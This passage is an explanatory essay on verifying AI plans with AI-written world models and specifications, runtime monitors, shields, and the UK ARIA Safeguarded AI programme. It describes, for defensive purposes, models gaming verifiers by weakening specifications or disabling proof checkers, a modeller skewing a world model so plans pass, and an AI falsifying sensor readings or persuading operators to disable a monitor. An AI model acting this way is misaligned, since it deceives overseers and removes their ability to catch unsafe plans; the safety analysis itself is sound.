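These results concern an agent's long-run performance, whereas a gatekeeper needs a limit on harm from the first action onwards. The hypotheses also have to be strong enough to certify a plan. "The inflow never exceeds 5" is strong enough to certify the 20-hour plan, but somebody still has to find out whether it is true.

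## Can AI be trusted to write the world model?

Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that engineers could write an accurate enough world model by hand for an AI that deals directly with the public, the economy or a sensitive ecosystem, so they would have AI write most of it. But the world model is needed because people can't accept an AI's plans without checking them, and a model written by AI would need checking for the same reason.

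### How an AI writes a model

A world model can be an ordinary computer program. For an AI that controls the chlorine in an outdoor swimming pool, the program could take the current chlorine level, subtract what sunlight and bathers destroy in an hour, add the dose, and return the new level. If it draws the number of bathers at random, it is a probabilistic program, and running it many times shows how often the level goes outside its limits. A chemist can read the line about sunlight and object to it, which nobody can do with the parameters of a neural network. Dalrymple and colleagues expect language models that learned from human code to write readable programs by default, but they see accuracy as a main challenge.

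An AI can build the world model by translating rules from documents into a formal language, which is called autoformalisation. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes 3DGen, a Microsoft Research system that translated the written standards for network messages this way, using automatically generated tests to correct its drafts. A verified compiler then turned the translations for 20 message formats into programs that read those messages safely. But these standards define what a correct message is, so a faithful translation can't be wrong about the world. A paper on pool chemistry can be wrong, or right only for indoor pools, and even a perfect translation will include the mistake.

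The AI can also write the world model as a program and correct it against data. *Code World Model* (2026) describes WorldCoder, an early system from 2024 that wrote its model in Python and revised it while acting in the environment. *CASSANDRA* (2026) points out that WorldCoder assumed the same action in the same situation always has the same result. Two later systems allow for chance, but only by choosing at random among fragments of code, and nobody had tested them in complicated random environments. A verifier also needs ranges without probabilities, such as "between 0 and 300 bathers", wherever the uncertainty is Knightian.

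*Mind-Studio* (2026) describes one such correction loop, for games in which players see only part of the state. The software replays recorded games in the AI-written model and sends up to 20 mismatches back to the language model, which writes a patch. The loop runs for at most three rounds. The resulting program is easy to inspect, but developers have to build a new one for every environment, as the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) notes.

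Dalrymple and colleagues would keep many candidate programs instead of one and weight them by how well they predict the data, as Bengio's guardrail does with its theories. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) does something similar for behaviour, using a language model to write many short Python programs that could each explain the movements researchers observed. This approach suits prediction better than verification, which also has to cover unlikely behaviours.

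### A perfect score with a rule missing

Board games are a good test for AI-written models because a program with the true rules can check them. In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, Aguilar Martín (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models the rules of a game and records of random play, and asked for a program that simulates the game. A referee compared the program with the real game on the recorded moves and sent back errors until none remained or the attempts ran out. This worked for tic-tac-toe and Connect Four. A standard search algorithm that planned with the AI-written Connect Four program beat the same language model, playing directly, by 29 games to 1. The experiments cost about $2 in total.

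Aguilar Martín then added a tiebreak to a small board game. If a game reaches its maximum length, the player with more material wins. The tiebreak decides only 2.5% of games between random players, but about half of the games between competent ones. The language model's instructions left it out. When the recorded games also happened not to include it, the AI-written program passed with 100% accuracy and then lost at play. To measure the effect, Aguilar Martín used a model hand-edited to omit the tiebreak. The model was right about at least 98% of the positions that came up in the search, but a planner using it won only 40.4% of games against an opponent with the true rules, compared with 49.5% for a planner that had the true rules.

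If a rule comes up in a random game with probability r, then N random games all miss it with probability

(1 − r)^N.

A test of 100 games misses the tiebreak rule about 8% of the time. If a rule comes up once in 1,000 games, the same test misses it 90% of the time, and reducing that to 1% would take about 4,600 games.

The language models wrote down the rules they were given but did not infer the missing tiebreak, even after Aguilar Martín added games chosen to show it. This is a single-author preprint about one family of models, and more capable models may be better at inferring rules. But the result is a bad sign for plans to refine world models against data, since the rules that matter most for safety are often ones that rarely appear in the data.

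Choosing the test cases well helped much more. For a game with hidden information, Aguilar Martín built a wrong model by hand. It made no mistakes in 8,156 checks from random games, but a planner using it lost every game. Replacing one of the 2,000 random games with a game by a trusted, competent player revealed four errors. However, someone who had the true rules still had to check the model's answers. Nobody has the true rules of a river or an epidemic, so the nearest equivalent is to try the AI's preferred plans in reality.

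### No program can check the meaning

A short program can check a proof, but nobody can write one that checks whether a world model matches the world or a specification matches what people meant. Nora Ammann writes in the May 2026 version of Dalrymple's thesis that when AI takes over the search for proofs, the trust base "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". Lahiri likewise says there is "no oracle" for specifications except the user.

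His example is a request to remove duplicates from a list. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, some people expect 1, 2, 3, 4 and others expect 1, 3, 4. An AI can write a specification, a program and a valid proof for either reading, and only the person who made the request knows which one is right.

Experts also misjudge specifications. GPT-4 wrote one for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. The specification required the result to contain no repeats and only elements that appear in both lists, and expert reviewers labelled it "strong". But a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. Lahiri's group found the gap with an automatic test that alters correct answers and checks whether the specification rejects the altered ones.

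### How often do AI-written specifications miss the point?

*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models write programs that provably meet a given specification. It collected 12,504 specifications in three languages for verified programming. At least one of nine models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Current models would presumably do better. On an older Dafny benchmark, where the program already exists and only the proof is missing, the success rate rose from 68% to 96% in just over a year.

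The team then read a random sample of the successful solutions. About 9% of the specifications were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations from a different language. So in roughly a quarter of the sample, the proof was valid but did not show what the task's author had intended. AI had done the translations, and an AI judge had compared them with the originals.

Asking for weaker properties doesn't remove the problem. In *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (2026), language models inserted checks into correct programs, and many of the checks failed on correct runs or let buggy versions pass. One required the length of a list to be at least zero, which is always true. An incomplete specification can still be useful. In Lahiri's survey of earlier work, AI-written conditions on the output of Java programs caught one in eight of the real bugs in a standard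 collection.

A harder test is to give the AI a faulty program and check whether the specification it writes exposes the fault. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, used 1,403 C programs that people had written for programming contests, 903 of them faulty. Three language models wrote specifications from the task description and the program, without being told whether the program was correct. A good specification makes verification fail if the program is faulty, but only about a quarter of the faulty programs got one. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did little better than the smaller models, at 26%.

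These figures may be too low. The researchers switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, and they could not classify 303 of GPT-5.5's specifications, some of which may have been correct. Their automatic labels also agreed only moderately with human labels.

One of their examples shows how the wrong specification can be easier to verify. The task is to count the cells in a diamond that starts as one cell and gains a layer of neighbours at each step. A correct program returns 2n(n − 1) + 1. When GPT-5.5 saw only the program, it copied the formula into the specification, and the verifier immediately proved that the program met it. When it also saw the task description, it defined the diamond layer by layer, which is closer to what the task means, but the verifier couldn't prove that the program matched this definition. Across the three models, 23% of specifications for correct programs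 passed when the AI saw only the code, and 18% when it also saw the description. Keeping only the specifications that pass therefore favours copies of the program.

If a trusted specification exists, researchers can ask for a proof that the AI's version is equivalent to it, as the CLEVER benchmark does. But someone must already have written a correct specification, and a failure is hard to diagnose. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) points out that the specification, the program or the prover may be at fault.

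### Checks on an AI-written model

People can still test an AI-written model in several ways, but how useful each test is depends on why the model is wrong. The AI that wrote the model may have made an unintentional mistake, it may share a mistake with the AI that makes the plans, or it may have deliberately written the model so that certain plans would pass.

| Check | What it looks like for the pool | What it misses |
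|---|---|---|
| Human audit | Chemists read the rules and the numbers | Rules that nobody thought of, and most of a model that is too long to read |
| Independent models | Another AI writes its own model, and people study the differences | Mistakes that both AIs make |
| Held-out prediction | The model predicts measurements that its author never saw | Rare events, and situations that only a new plan creates |
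| Generated counterexamples | A program looks for situations where the model fails or two candidate models disagree | Anything that no candidate includes, and cases where nobody knows the right answer |
| Credence in established models | Auditors check how much weight the AI gives the textbook model of pool chemistry | Hazards that no textbook covers, and faults in the other candidates |

### Honest mistakes

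Different checks work well together for catching honest mistakes. A wrong rate for the loss of chlorine shows up within days if the model has to predict new measurements. If an AI that learned only from winter records gives the textbook model, which includes a term for sunlight, a weight of one in a million, the auditors know that something is wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues ask for "sufficient credence" in such models without fixing a number. If a gatekeeper ignores theories whose weight is below some cutoff, as in the guardrail of Bengio and colleagues, the textbook model can block a plan only if its weight stays above the cutoff.

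A chemist who reviews 100 lines an hour would need 1,000 hours to audit a model of 100,000 lines, and an AI may be able to rewrite that model overnight. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to shorten the reading. One language model translates a formal statement back into plain English without seeing the original request, and another compares the translation with the request. In one case, the request was for a program that removes the first element of a list, but the formal version described a program that removes the last. The translation made the mistake obvious. Verification had not caught it, and all 182 faulty Dafny specifications in the paper's benchmark pass verification.

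On the Dafny examples, claimcheck caught 94.5% of the faulty specifications and cleared 91.7% of the good ones. If those rates held for a world model with 1,000 statements, 50 of them wrong, the tool would flag about 47 wrong statements and 79 right ones, so people would have to read 126 statements instead of 1,000. It would also miss about three wrong statements, and a planner that searches hard may need only one of them to find an unsafe plan that passes the check. The real rates could be worse, because the benchmark's statements are short and stand alone. The strongest judge the team tested was nearly as accurate without the translation step.

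The tool compares a statement with the request. If the request wrongly assumes that rain doesn't dilute a pool, a model faithful to the request will contain the same error.

People often find it easier to judge concrete cases than to read formulas. TiCoder, a tool that Lahiri describes, looks for inputs on which several AI-written programs disagree and asks the user about them. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of correct judgements about AI-written code rose from 40% to 84%. A chemist could answer similar questions about candidate models of a pool. If one model predicts that a thunderstorm would leave the chlorine near 2 milligrams per litre and another predicts near 0.5, the chemist could judge which is right. The question would not come up, however, if none of the models included rain. Dalrymple and colleagues likewise suggest having AI generate cases in which two candidate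 specifications differ.

### When the planner and the modeller share a mistake

Pool operators add both acid and chlorine to the water. If the circulation pump stops while dosing continues, the two can mix in a pipe and give off poisonous chlorine gas. Stopping the pump at night saves electricity, so a planning AI that doesn't account for the gas may well propose it. If the modelling AI doesn't account for the gas either, the world model has no variable for it, and the verifier approves the plan.

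Suppose each AI misses a hazard like this 1% of the time. Both would miss it once in 10,000 cases if their errors were independent, but once in 100 if the same training gave them the same blind spot. Dalrymple's original workflow uses copies of one frontier model for the modelling jobs. If the planner also comes from that model, once in 100 is the more realistic figure.

Models from different companies also tend to fail on the same tasks. In the Dafny tests by Bursuc and colleagues, each of the nine models failed on between 32% and 64% of the tasks. If the failures had been independent, all nine would have failed together on about one task in 1,600, but they did so on more than one in six. Some tasks are hard for any model, and some specifications may be impossible to meet, so the joint failure rate overstates how often the models make the same mistake. It still shows that agreement among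 nine models is much weaker evidence than agreement among nine independent experts.

An AI that sees another's work can also pick up its errors. The three models in Wang and colleagues' study wrote 185 specifications that wrongly let a faulty program pass. Some were too weak, but 111 described the program's faulty behaviour as correct. Giving the AI more attempts did not reliably help. GPT-5.5's share of faithful specifications peaked after the first round of repairs and then fell, perhaps because the error messages pushed it towards describing whatever the program did. A modelling AI that can read the planner's proposal may similarly write a world model in which the proposal makes sense.

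Developers can easily deal with this part of the problem by not showing the modelling AI any plans. In experiments on claimcheck, the system caught 6 to 9 percentage points fewer of the faulty statements when the translating model could see the original request. By contrast, using one Gemini model as both translator and judge changed the overall score by at most 1.1 points. That is weak evidence that different models are unnecessary, because the researchers planted the faults, and Gemini would not make those faults itself.

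Keeping the plans secret doesn't remove what both AIs learned in training. The most useful checks on that bring in outside knowledge, such as measurements, chemists who have seen accidents, and some weight given to the handbook that warns about the gas. The chemists help less if they get their answers from the same AI. Measurements help only if somebody takes the right ones. For example, a year of chlorine readings from a pool won't show the problem if the pump never stopped during that year.

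### When the modeller wants a plan to pass

A modelling AI might also distort the model on purpose. If developers reward the AI whenever the verifier approves a plan, they train it to write models that make plans pass. Something like this happens with specifications. Amster and colleagues describe AlphaVerus, a system that checks whether a trivial program can satisfy each specification, because an AI rewarded for verified code otherwise learns to weaken the specification. Bursuc and colleagues found language models trying to cheat in their experiments and wrote a script to catch it. The script looks, for example, for commands that switch off the proof checker and for requirements that a language model has replaced with the word "true".

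Those tricks are easy to spot, but choosing convenient numbers isn't. Suppose a risk in the pool model is the product of five factors, and for each one the AI picks a value 10% below the best estimate. Every value could be within the published range, yet the calculated risk would be only 59% (0.9^5) of what it should be. The auditors can prevent this by requiring each range to cover all published values, but the AI can still leave out a factor.

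Held-out prediction is a poor defence here. An AI that knows how people test models can keep the model accurate wherever there are records and change only its predictions for situations that have not occurred yet. The missing tiebreak shows how small such a change can be, though it arose without any intention to deceive. The credence test has the same weakness, because the AI knows which textbook models the auditors will ask about and can give those their proper weight.

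A second world model written by a different developer's AI is more promising than one written by a copy of the original AI. It would probably not have the same convenient gap, and the differences between the two world models would lead auditors to the gap. A copy may have the same reasons to leave out the same thing, and could do so without communicating with the original. The modelling team should also finalize the world model before the planner starts work, so that nobody can adjust it to a particular plan, but this only helps if the modelling AI can't guess which plans are coming.

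Another option is to reward an AI only for finding faults in the world model. People needn't trust this AI much, because a missing hazard is hard to think of but often easy to confirm once named. For example, any laboratory can check that mixing acid and pool chlorine produces toxic gas. People can also check a certificate that a plan is safe in the model without much trust in the AI that wrote it. But if the AI finds no faults, the model may still have some, and an AI trying to get the plan approved could stop looking early.

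Ammann's thesis assumes that AI can speed up formal modelling and verification substantially without people having to trust it blindly, but that the amount of leverage "still depends on how aligned and reliable these systems are". It lists as an open question whether to assume that frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030. If proofs are checked mechanically, the search for solutions doesn't depend on the AI's alignment and reliability, but the model and the specification still do.

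Dalrymple originally limited the modelling assistants to roughly human ability, which gives people a fair chance of catching one that cheats. But the assistants and their human reviewers then have to think of every hazard that a much stronger planner might run into.

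## Can the system notice in use that its model is failing?

A world model can pass every audit and still be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore propose further safeguards for when the AI is in use. A runtime monitor compares what happens with what the world model allows. If the two disagree, a simpler backup controller, which engineers have verified separately, takes over from the AI. The AI is also allowed to act only for a limited time before the verifier has to approve it again.

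### One hour into the storm

In the water tank example, the level starts at 50 units and must stay between 10 and 90. The certificate for an outflow of 3 units an hour covers inflows from 2 to 4. Then a storm upstream raises the inflow to 5.

The monitor can work out the inflow from the gauge and the valve, without measuring it directly. After an hour the level has gone from 50 to 52 and the valve has let out 3, so the inflow must have averaged 3 + 2 = 5. The proof doesn't cover that value, so the monitor hands the valve over to the backup.

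The backup opens the valve to an outflow of 6. Its certificate uses a wider model, in which the inflow can be anything from 0 to 6. The level then cannot rise, and it falls by at most 6 units an hour, so it stays above 10 for at least

(52 − 10) / 6 = 7 hours.

Without the monitor, the tank would have overflowed after 20 hours. The monitor gives the operators seven hours to find out what has changed and repair the model. If the inflow stays at 5, the level will be 45 at the end of those seven hours. From that level, an outflow of 3.3 passes a new 24-hour check for inflows from 2 to 5, because it keeps the level between 13.8 and 85.8.

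The backup greatly improves the guarantee, though it would be a poor way to run the tank every day because it drains the water whether or not anybody needs it. With a 0.001 chance of model error an hour, the proof alone guaranteed a safe year with a probability of only about 0.00016. If the monitor catches every wrong hour in time, and the backup's own model fails in one alarm out of 100, the tank fails with a probability of at most 0.00001 an hour. The guaranteed probability of a safe year then rises to about 0.92.

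Real gauges are less exact. If the gauge can be off by 1 unit in either direction, the measured rise since the start can be off by 2, so the monitor should sound the alarm only when the measured rise exceeds the model's maximum by more than 2. The true level may then be up to 4 units above the model's worst case before an alarm is certain. This is harmless here because the worst case was 74 and the limit is 90. The monitor would detect an inflow of 5 within four hours and an inflow of 4.5 within eight. Smaller errors take longer to detect but do less damage in the meantime.

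The monitor compares each reading with the start of the plan. If it compared each reading only with the one an hour before, it would need the same 2 units of slack every hour. The level could then rise by 3 units an hour without an alarm, and the tank would overflow after 13 hours and 20 minutes.

### Permission that runs out

A monitor can also fail without anybody noticing, for example because its computer has crashed. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying the AI for a fixed period, after which operations stop or go into a safe mode unless the verifier has approved it again. In the tank example, the backup would then take over even if no alarm had sounded.

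A shorter period also makes it practical to use a more cautious model. Over 24 hours, no constant outflow is safe for every inflow from 0 to 6. Over six hours, an outflow of 3 is safe, because the level can move by at most 18 units in either direction and stays between 32 and 68. An operator who renewed the permission every six hours from a new gauge reading could use the wide model for the AI's own plans, and the storm would not have broken the guarantee.

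Each period also has to end in a safe state. A certificate for the first ten minutes of a flight is of little use unless the aircraft can land afterwards. The verifier should therefore approve a plan only if the backup can handle every state in which the plan might end. In the tank example, the backup can handle any level between 10 and 90, since it can close the valve when the level is low and open it when the level is high.

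### Simplex and ModelPlex

The Simplex architecture, published in 1998, long before anyone proposed guaranteed-safe AI, pairs an experimental controller with a highly reliable one so that engineers can upgrade control software while the system runs. According to Mitsch and Platzer's *ModelPlex* (2016), it focuses on switching when the experimental controller misses a deadline or violates its specification. This protects against a faulty controller but assumes that the machine and its surroundings behave as the model describes.

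A gatekeeper has the same limitation, because it checks the AI's action against the model but never checks the model against the world. Mitsch and Platzer's method, ModelPlex, makes both checks. It starts from a theorem already proved about a model and uses a theorem prover to turn the model into conditions that a computer can check while the machine runs.

Their example is also a water tank. The controller measures the level x at least once every ε seconds and then sets the net flow f into the tank. By the theorem, the level never passes the maximum m as long as f is at least −1 and at most (m − x)/ε, because such a flow can at most fill the remaining space before the next measurement.

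An alarm at the level m would be useless, since it would go off when the water was already running over. ModelPlex asks something else of each pair of measurements, namely whether at least one run of the model leads from the earlier to the later one. In that form the question is too slow to answer in operation, because the model contains a loop and a differential equation. The theorem prover therefore rewrites it step by step, proving each step, until only arithmetic is left:

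−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε,  x⁺ = x + f·t,  x ≥ 0,  x⁺ ≥ 0,  0 ≤ t ≤ ε.

Here x⁺ is the new level and t is the time since the last measurement. If a pair of measurements satisfies all of these conditions, the safety theorem covers what happened between them. A practical version also allows some slack around the expected level, for the same reason as in the gauge example.

ModelPlex derives three monitors in this way. The controller monitor checks each decision before the valve moves. The model monitor checks afterwards whether the tank's response fits the model. The prediction monitor checks whether a disturbance of up to a stated size could make the tank unsafe before the next measurement.

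Mitsch and Platzer tried the controller monitor and the model monitor in a simulated tank with a maximum level of 1 and a decision every 2 seconds. The controller kept choosing the same inflow, which was too much by the third decision, at 4 seconds. The controller monitor rejected that decision, and a fail-safe action drained the tank. Between 12 and 14 seconds, the simulation added an inflow of 1/20 per second that the model did not contain. The controller's choices during that time were all permitted, so the controller monitor did not detect the change. The model monitor detected it at 14 seconds, and the fail-safe action kept the tank within its limits.

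This worked because the extra inflow could add only a tenth of the tank's height in 2 seconds. It was a single run with a disturbance the researchers chose, so it illustrates the mechanism but provides little evidence of how often it would succeed. Mitsch and Platzer acknowledge that no monitor can guarantee safety if there is no limit on how far reality may differ from the model, because the damage can happen between two measurements. The fail-safe action is then only the earliest possible attempt to limit the damage.

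Controller monitors can be short. For a water tank, a cruise control, a ground robot and a speed-limit controller, the newer of the two provers generated them in 0.3 to 23.4 seconds, with 12 to 163 operations each. Monitors for a whole model can be much longer. The older prover's monitor for the speed-limit system had 19,850 operations. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends the method to systems whose sensors can measure only part of the state. Nora Ammann's May 2026 version of Dalrymple's thesis includes run-time monitoring among the tools ARIA wants developers to build.

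### Shields for agents that learn

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) describe a kind of gatekeeper for reinforcement learning called a "shield", which they compute before training from a safety specification and a coarse model of the agent's surroundings. They treat the problem as a game in which the surroundings may do anything the model allows and the agent has to respond. An algorithm finds all the states from which the agent can stay safe forever, and the shield permits only actions certain to lead to one of them. The shield can either give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from or replace any unsafe action the agent chooses.

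One of their experiments uses a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second while the inlet valve is open, and up to 1 litre flows out each second whether or not it is open. The agent must keep each valve setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. It must learn to save energy, and it must never let the tank overflow or run dry. The shield does not let the agent open the valve above 93 litres, because three seconds of the fastest inflow add 6 litres. Computing the shield meant solving a game with 602 states, which took less than a second. Agents learned the best policy with or without a shield, but significantly faster with one.

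In another experiment, an agent learned to drive a simulated car around a block. The shield's only input was which side of the car had a wall less than 60 pixels away. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of the simulation.

However, the shield stops protecting the tank when an observation contradicts the model. It has to work only where the model is right, so the algorithm counts any such observation as a win for the agent. Every action after that leads to a state that counts as won, and the shield permits them all. The software detects the contradiction, so engineers could easily connect it to an alarm and a backup, but the shield itself includes neither.

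*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the method simpler to apply. It uses small simulated grid worlds. In one, the agent has to cross slippery ground to a goal without sliding into lava, and in another it has to avoid an adversary. A single command translates the simulator into a model for the verification program PRISM, and the software computes the shield once, before training. The researchers trained agents without a shield and with shields at several risk thresholds, averaging five runs for each. They report that in the world with the adversary, the shield let the agent concentrate on its task instead of learning to escape by trial and error.

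Users of this software don't have to write or read the model. That is reasonable in a simulator, because the software derives the model from the environment itself. Nobody can generate a model of a river that way, so the user of a shield for a real tank would also need a monitor to detect when the model is failing.

### What a monitor misses

The tank's monitor catches some errors in the world model, such as inflows outside the expected range. It would also catch the downstream factory that pumps water back into the stream, as soon as a large outflow pushed the inflow above 4. But if the gauge always reads 20 units too low, the changes in its readings are still correct, so the monitor raises no alarm while the tank fills to the brim. The monitor would also miss a chemical spill, because the water level doesn't reveal one.

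An adversary cannot defeat the tank's monitor just by keeping the inflow between 2 and 4, because the theorem holds for every inflow in that range, including those the adversary chooses. The adversary has to falsify the readings or do harm through something the model leaves out. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, falsified readings by replaying recordings of normal operation while it damaged centrifuges in an Iranian uranium plant. An AI that could write to the gauge's data could do the same, so the monitor needs sensors and connections that the AI cannot reach.

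Harm is harder to prevent when it comes through something the model leaves out. If the AI that controls the valve also writes messages to the operators, it could persuade one of them to switch off the monitor, and every reading would be in range until then.

Some harm is done before anybody can see it. An insulin pump can stop at once, but the insulin that it has already injected goes on lowering the patient's blood sugar for hours. With a released pathogen, the first observation may be a sick patient. For the defence to work,

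time to notice + time to switch + time the backup needs < time until the harm is done.

The tank easily satisfies this condition. For the pathogen, the right-hand side is close to zero because the harm begins with the release, so safety depends entirely on the check before the action.

### When the backup fails too

The backup's certificate also depends on a world model. If the inflow reaches 8, the level rises by 2 units an hour even with the valve at 6, and the tank overflows 19 hours after the handover. The assumption that the backup fails in only one alarm out of 100 is also doubtful, since a storm that pushes the inflow above 4 may also push it above 6. The two controllers share a valve, so if it sticks, neither can change the outflow.

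The remedy is to make the backup assume as little as possible. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a self-driving car that follows a full rulebook in the situations its designers foresaw. In other situations, a backup system has to meet only a smaller core of safety requirements, under weaker assumptions about the road. There could be several such levels. Each assumption the designers drop tends to shorten the time for which they can guarantee safety. The tank's backup doesn't use the gauge after the handover, and its guarantee lasts seven hours. If it used the gauge to close the valve at 20 units and reopen it at 80, it could keep the level safe for as long as the inflow stayed between 0 and 6, but only if the gauge was right.

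Many systems have no fallback as simple as an open valve. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that nobody can safely switch off the controller of a moving car, so the backup has to bring the car to a safe stop. It must still find the edge of the road and avoid other traffic, which takes much of the same equipment and many of the same assumptions as ordinary driving. The problem gets worse as the AI's task gets harder. If people use an AI because no simpler controller can run the system, they will struggle to find a simpler backup for emergencies.

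### Which domains suit this defence

The defence works best when instruments can measure the danger, the danger develops slowly, and the operators can undo what the AI has done.

| Domain | Do instruments show the danger? | Time to react | Can the operators recover? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reservoir, heating of a building | Yes | Hours | Yes |
| Frequency of a power grid | Yes | Seconds | Usually, if reserves start automatically |
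| Insulin pump | Yes, after a delay | Minutes to hours | Partly, because the injected dose keeps working |
| Self-driving car | Only what its sensors pick up | Seconds or less | Only if the backup can stop safely |
| DNA synthesiser | No, the harm happens elsewhere | None once somebody releases the product | No |
| Chatbot | Rarely | None once somebody has acted on the message | Rarely |

The grid belongs in the upper half of the table despite its speed, because batteries and reserve plants can respond without waiting for people. Engineers can test them in advance, and there is only one number to monitor.

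The lower rows include several of the dangers that led researchers to propose guaranteed-safe AI, such as engineered pathogens and the manipulation of people. In these cases, a monitor can do little to make up for a wrong world model. Operators can sometimes change the task in a way that gives a monitor more time to work. A laboratory could keep each new DNA sample in a locked freezer until a second team has examined it, and a bank could hold an AI's payments for a day before they become final. Such delays reduce the speed that people wanted from the AI, and they help only if somebody knows what to look for.

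## Why did the UK's Safeguarded AI programme change course?

ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme aimed to show that a verified AI could run part of a real system, such as a power grid. Work began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. In November 2025 ARIA stopped the part that would have trained verified controllers, and later dropped its plan to deploy them in physical industries. The programme now funds eight projects that try to prove software and hardware secure.

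### What the money was for

Dalrymple had divided the programme into tooling, machine learning and applications, and tooling came first. ARIA chose 22 theory projects, most of them at universities, to design languages in which people and AI systems can write world models, specifications and certificates. Together the projects are to produce a single definition of these languages, about as long as a dissertation. Mirco Giacobbe's project in Birmingham, for example, deals with supermartingale certificates (the kind used to bound the incubator's risk) for requirements written in temporal logic. Vanessa Kosoy, who helped create infra-Bayesianism, had a project on learning theory. In August 2026 ARIA listed 15 of the projects as active and seven, including Kosoy's, as closed.

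Other teams turn the theory into software that people and AI agents can use. ARIA set aside £14.2 million for them in early 2025 and expected to fund three to six teams, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's funding notice, *ARIA*.

ARIA planned to give one non-profit organisation £18 million, nearly a third of the whole budget, for machine learning research. Up to five teams had three and a half months to write full proposals. The winner would have had to work in a secure environment with serious measures against leaks of model weights and algorithmic ideas, and Dalrymple expected that much of the research would not be public by default.

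Dalrymple originally planned to leave applications until last. People who commented on the first version of his thesis wanted earlier evidence that somebody could use the results. He therefore moved the first applications call forward, so that people who ran supply chains or energy networks could tell the toolmakers what they needed.

### What the applications teams have produced

Nine applications teams started work in April 2025, two of them led by Oxford researchers, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). ARIA had invited proposals from fields such as energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications.

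One of the teams works on business processes, such as an organisation's routine steps for approving an invoice. Companies increasingly use AI to analyse or automate these. According to the University of Oxford, Nobuko Yoshida and Dave Parker set out to build probabilistic models of such processes, analyse the automated versions with the verification program PRISM, and evaluate them against safety benchmarks.

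ARIA gives the most detail about SAILS (Safeguarded AI for Logistics and Supply Chain Management), a team led by Dei Vilkinsons and Ciaran Morinan, who run the start-up HASH. The team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built a library and mathematical models of the processes they described, and picked out the most promising uses for a verified AI. It is now working with industrial partners to build and test products.

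Interviews are a sensible place to start, because a world model of a supply chain consists largely of facts that only the people involved know. Suppose a hospital uses at most 30 doses of a drug a week and a new order takes at most three weeks to arrive. If a planner reorders whenever the stock falls to 90 doses, the hospital will never run out. But if a customs check can stretch delivery to five weeks, the planner has to reorder at 150 doses, and the proof that 90 is enough no longer applies. A logistics manager may know about the customs check even if it isn't in last year's records.

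SAILS has produced parts of a world model and a list of uses for it. ARIA's account of the team's work includes no verified controller and no comparison with how companies plan deliveries today. The first phase was only supposed to prepare for such a test. The second phase, in which teams would have deployed a verified AI, never opened.

### Stopping the machine-learning phase

Dalrymple explained the first cancellation in an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Every new frontier model in the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected at that point. Measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI capabilities, showed the same thing. He stressed that he was responding to four or five models in a row, not to a single surprise.

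When applications for the £18 million were about to close, Dalrymple told Nora Ammann and ARIA's chief technology officer that he would more likely than not select nobody. He now saw a dedicated team as much less valuable, because he expected general-purpose models to acquire many of the necessary skills soon without its help. The technology officer asked why they didn't just stop. Dalrymple hadn't realised they could, and he quickly agreed.

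His reasoning is stronger for some of the planned work than for the rest. The cancelled team would have adapted frontier models to write world models and find proofs. Developers already train frontier models to write code and do mathematics, so these skills should improve by default. But the team would also have trained controllers so that a verifier could check them, and companies that sell general-purpose AI have much less reason to work on that. AI agents may get good enough at machine-learning research to do this work, but someone would still have to request and fund it.

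ARIA moved the £18 million into tooling. The tools were originally for controlling physical systems, but Dalrymple now wanted them to also serve software and hardware verification, groups of AI agents whose work people can audit, and more informal kinds of knowledge. He also gave up the secrecy. ARIA will release the tools as open source, and Dalrymple hopes that AI companies will use them to train the next generation of models. A proof checker is well suited to this training because a proof has to cover every case, whereas a program can pass a set of tests by cheating. If the next models learn to prove things with ARIA's tools, the tools will become more useful.

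### ARIA's two reasons

In the May 2026 rewrite of Dalrymple's thesis, Ammann gives two reasons for the change of course. First, progress in frontier AI "has moved faster than expected", so ARIA put the machine-learning money into tooling. Second, "timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow has become less likely", so ARIA worked on "societal resilience" instead. She does not say which events made agreement less likely.

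ARIA gives a more specific reason for dropping the second phase of physical applications. It had planned to offer a safer way of using powerful AI than a general-purpose chat service, with customers reaching the AI only through a gatekeeper. This would have reduced the danger most if developers had held their riskiest models back from open release. ARIA writes that the speed of progress has disproved the hypothesis that they might do so. Once anyone can use a dangerous model directly, a gatekeeper protects the customers who choose it but doesn't stop other people from using the model without one.

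The two reasons are connected, although ARIA does not spell out how. In Dalrymple's game between rival AI powers, agreement is stable only if verified systems earn more than 5% of what unconstrained AI would earn. Suppose verified systems earn £6 billion a year and unconstrained AI would earn £100 billion. The share is 6%, so agreement can be stable. If unconstrained AI improves until it would earn £200 billion, the same £6 billion is only 3%, and agreement is no longer stable, even though the verified systems work as well as before. Better AI would also make verified systems more profitable, so the share need not fall this far, but it does fall if verification improves more slowly than everything else.

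Resilience doesn't depend on agreement in the same way. A water company that installs a verified firewall is better protected even if no other company or country does the same. This is a considerable retreat from the 2024 plan, in which the programme would have helped persuade governments and AI companies to restrain themselves. Ammann still holds a weaker form of that hope. She wants working examples to change what people believe is achievable, and she expects this influence to build slowly.

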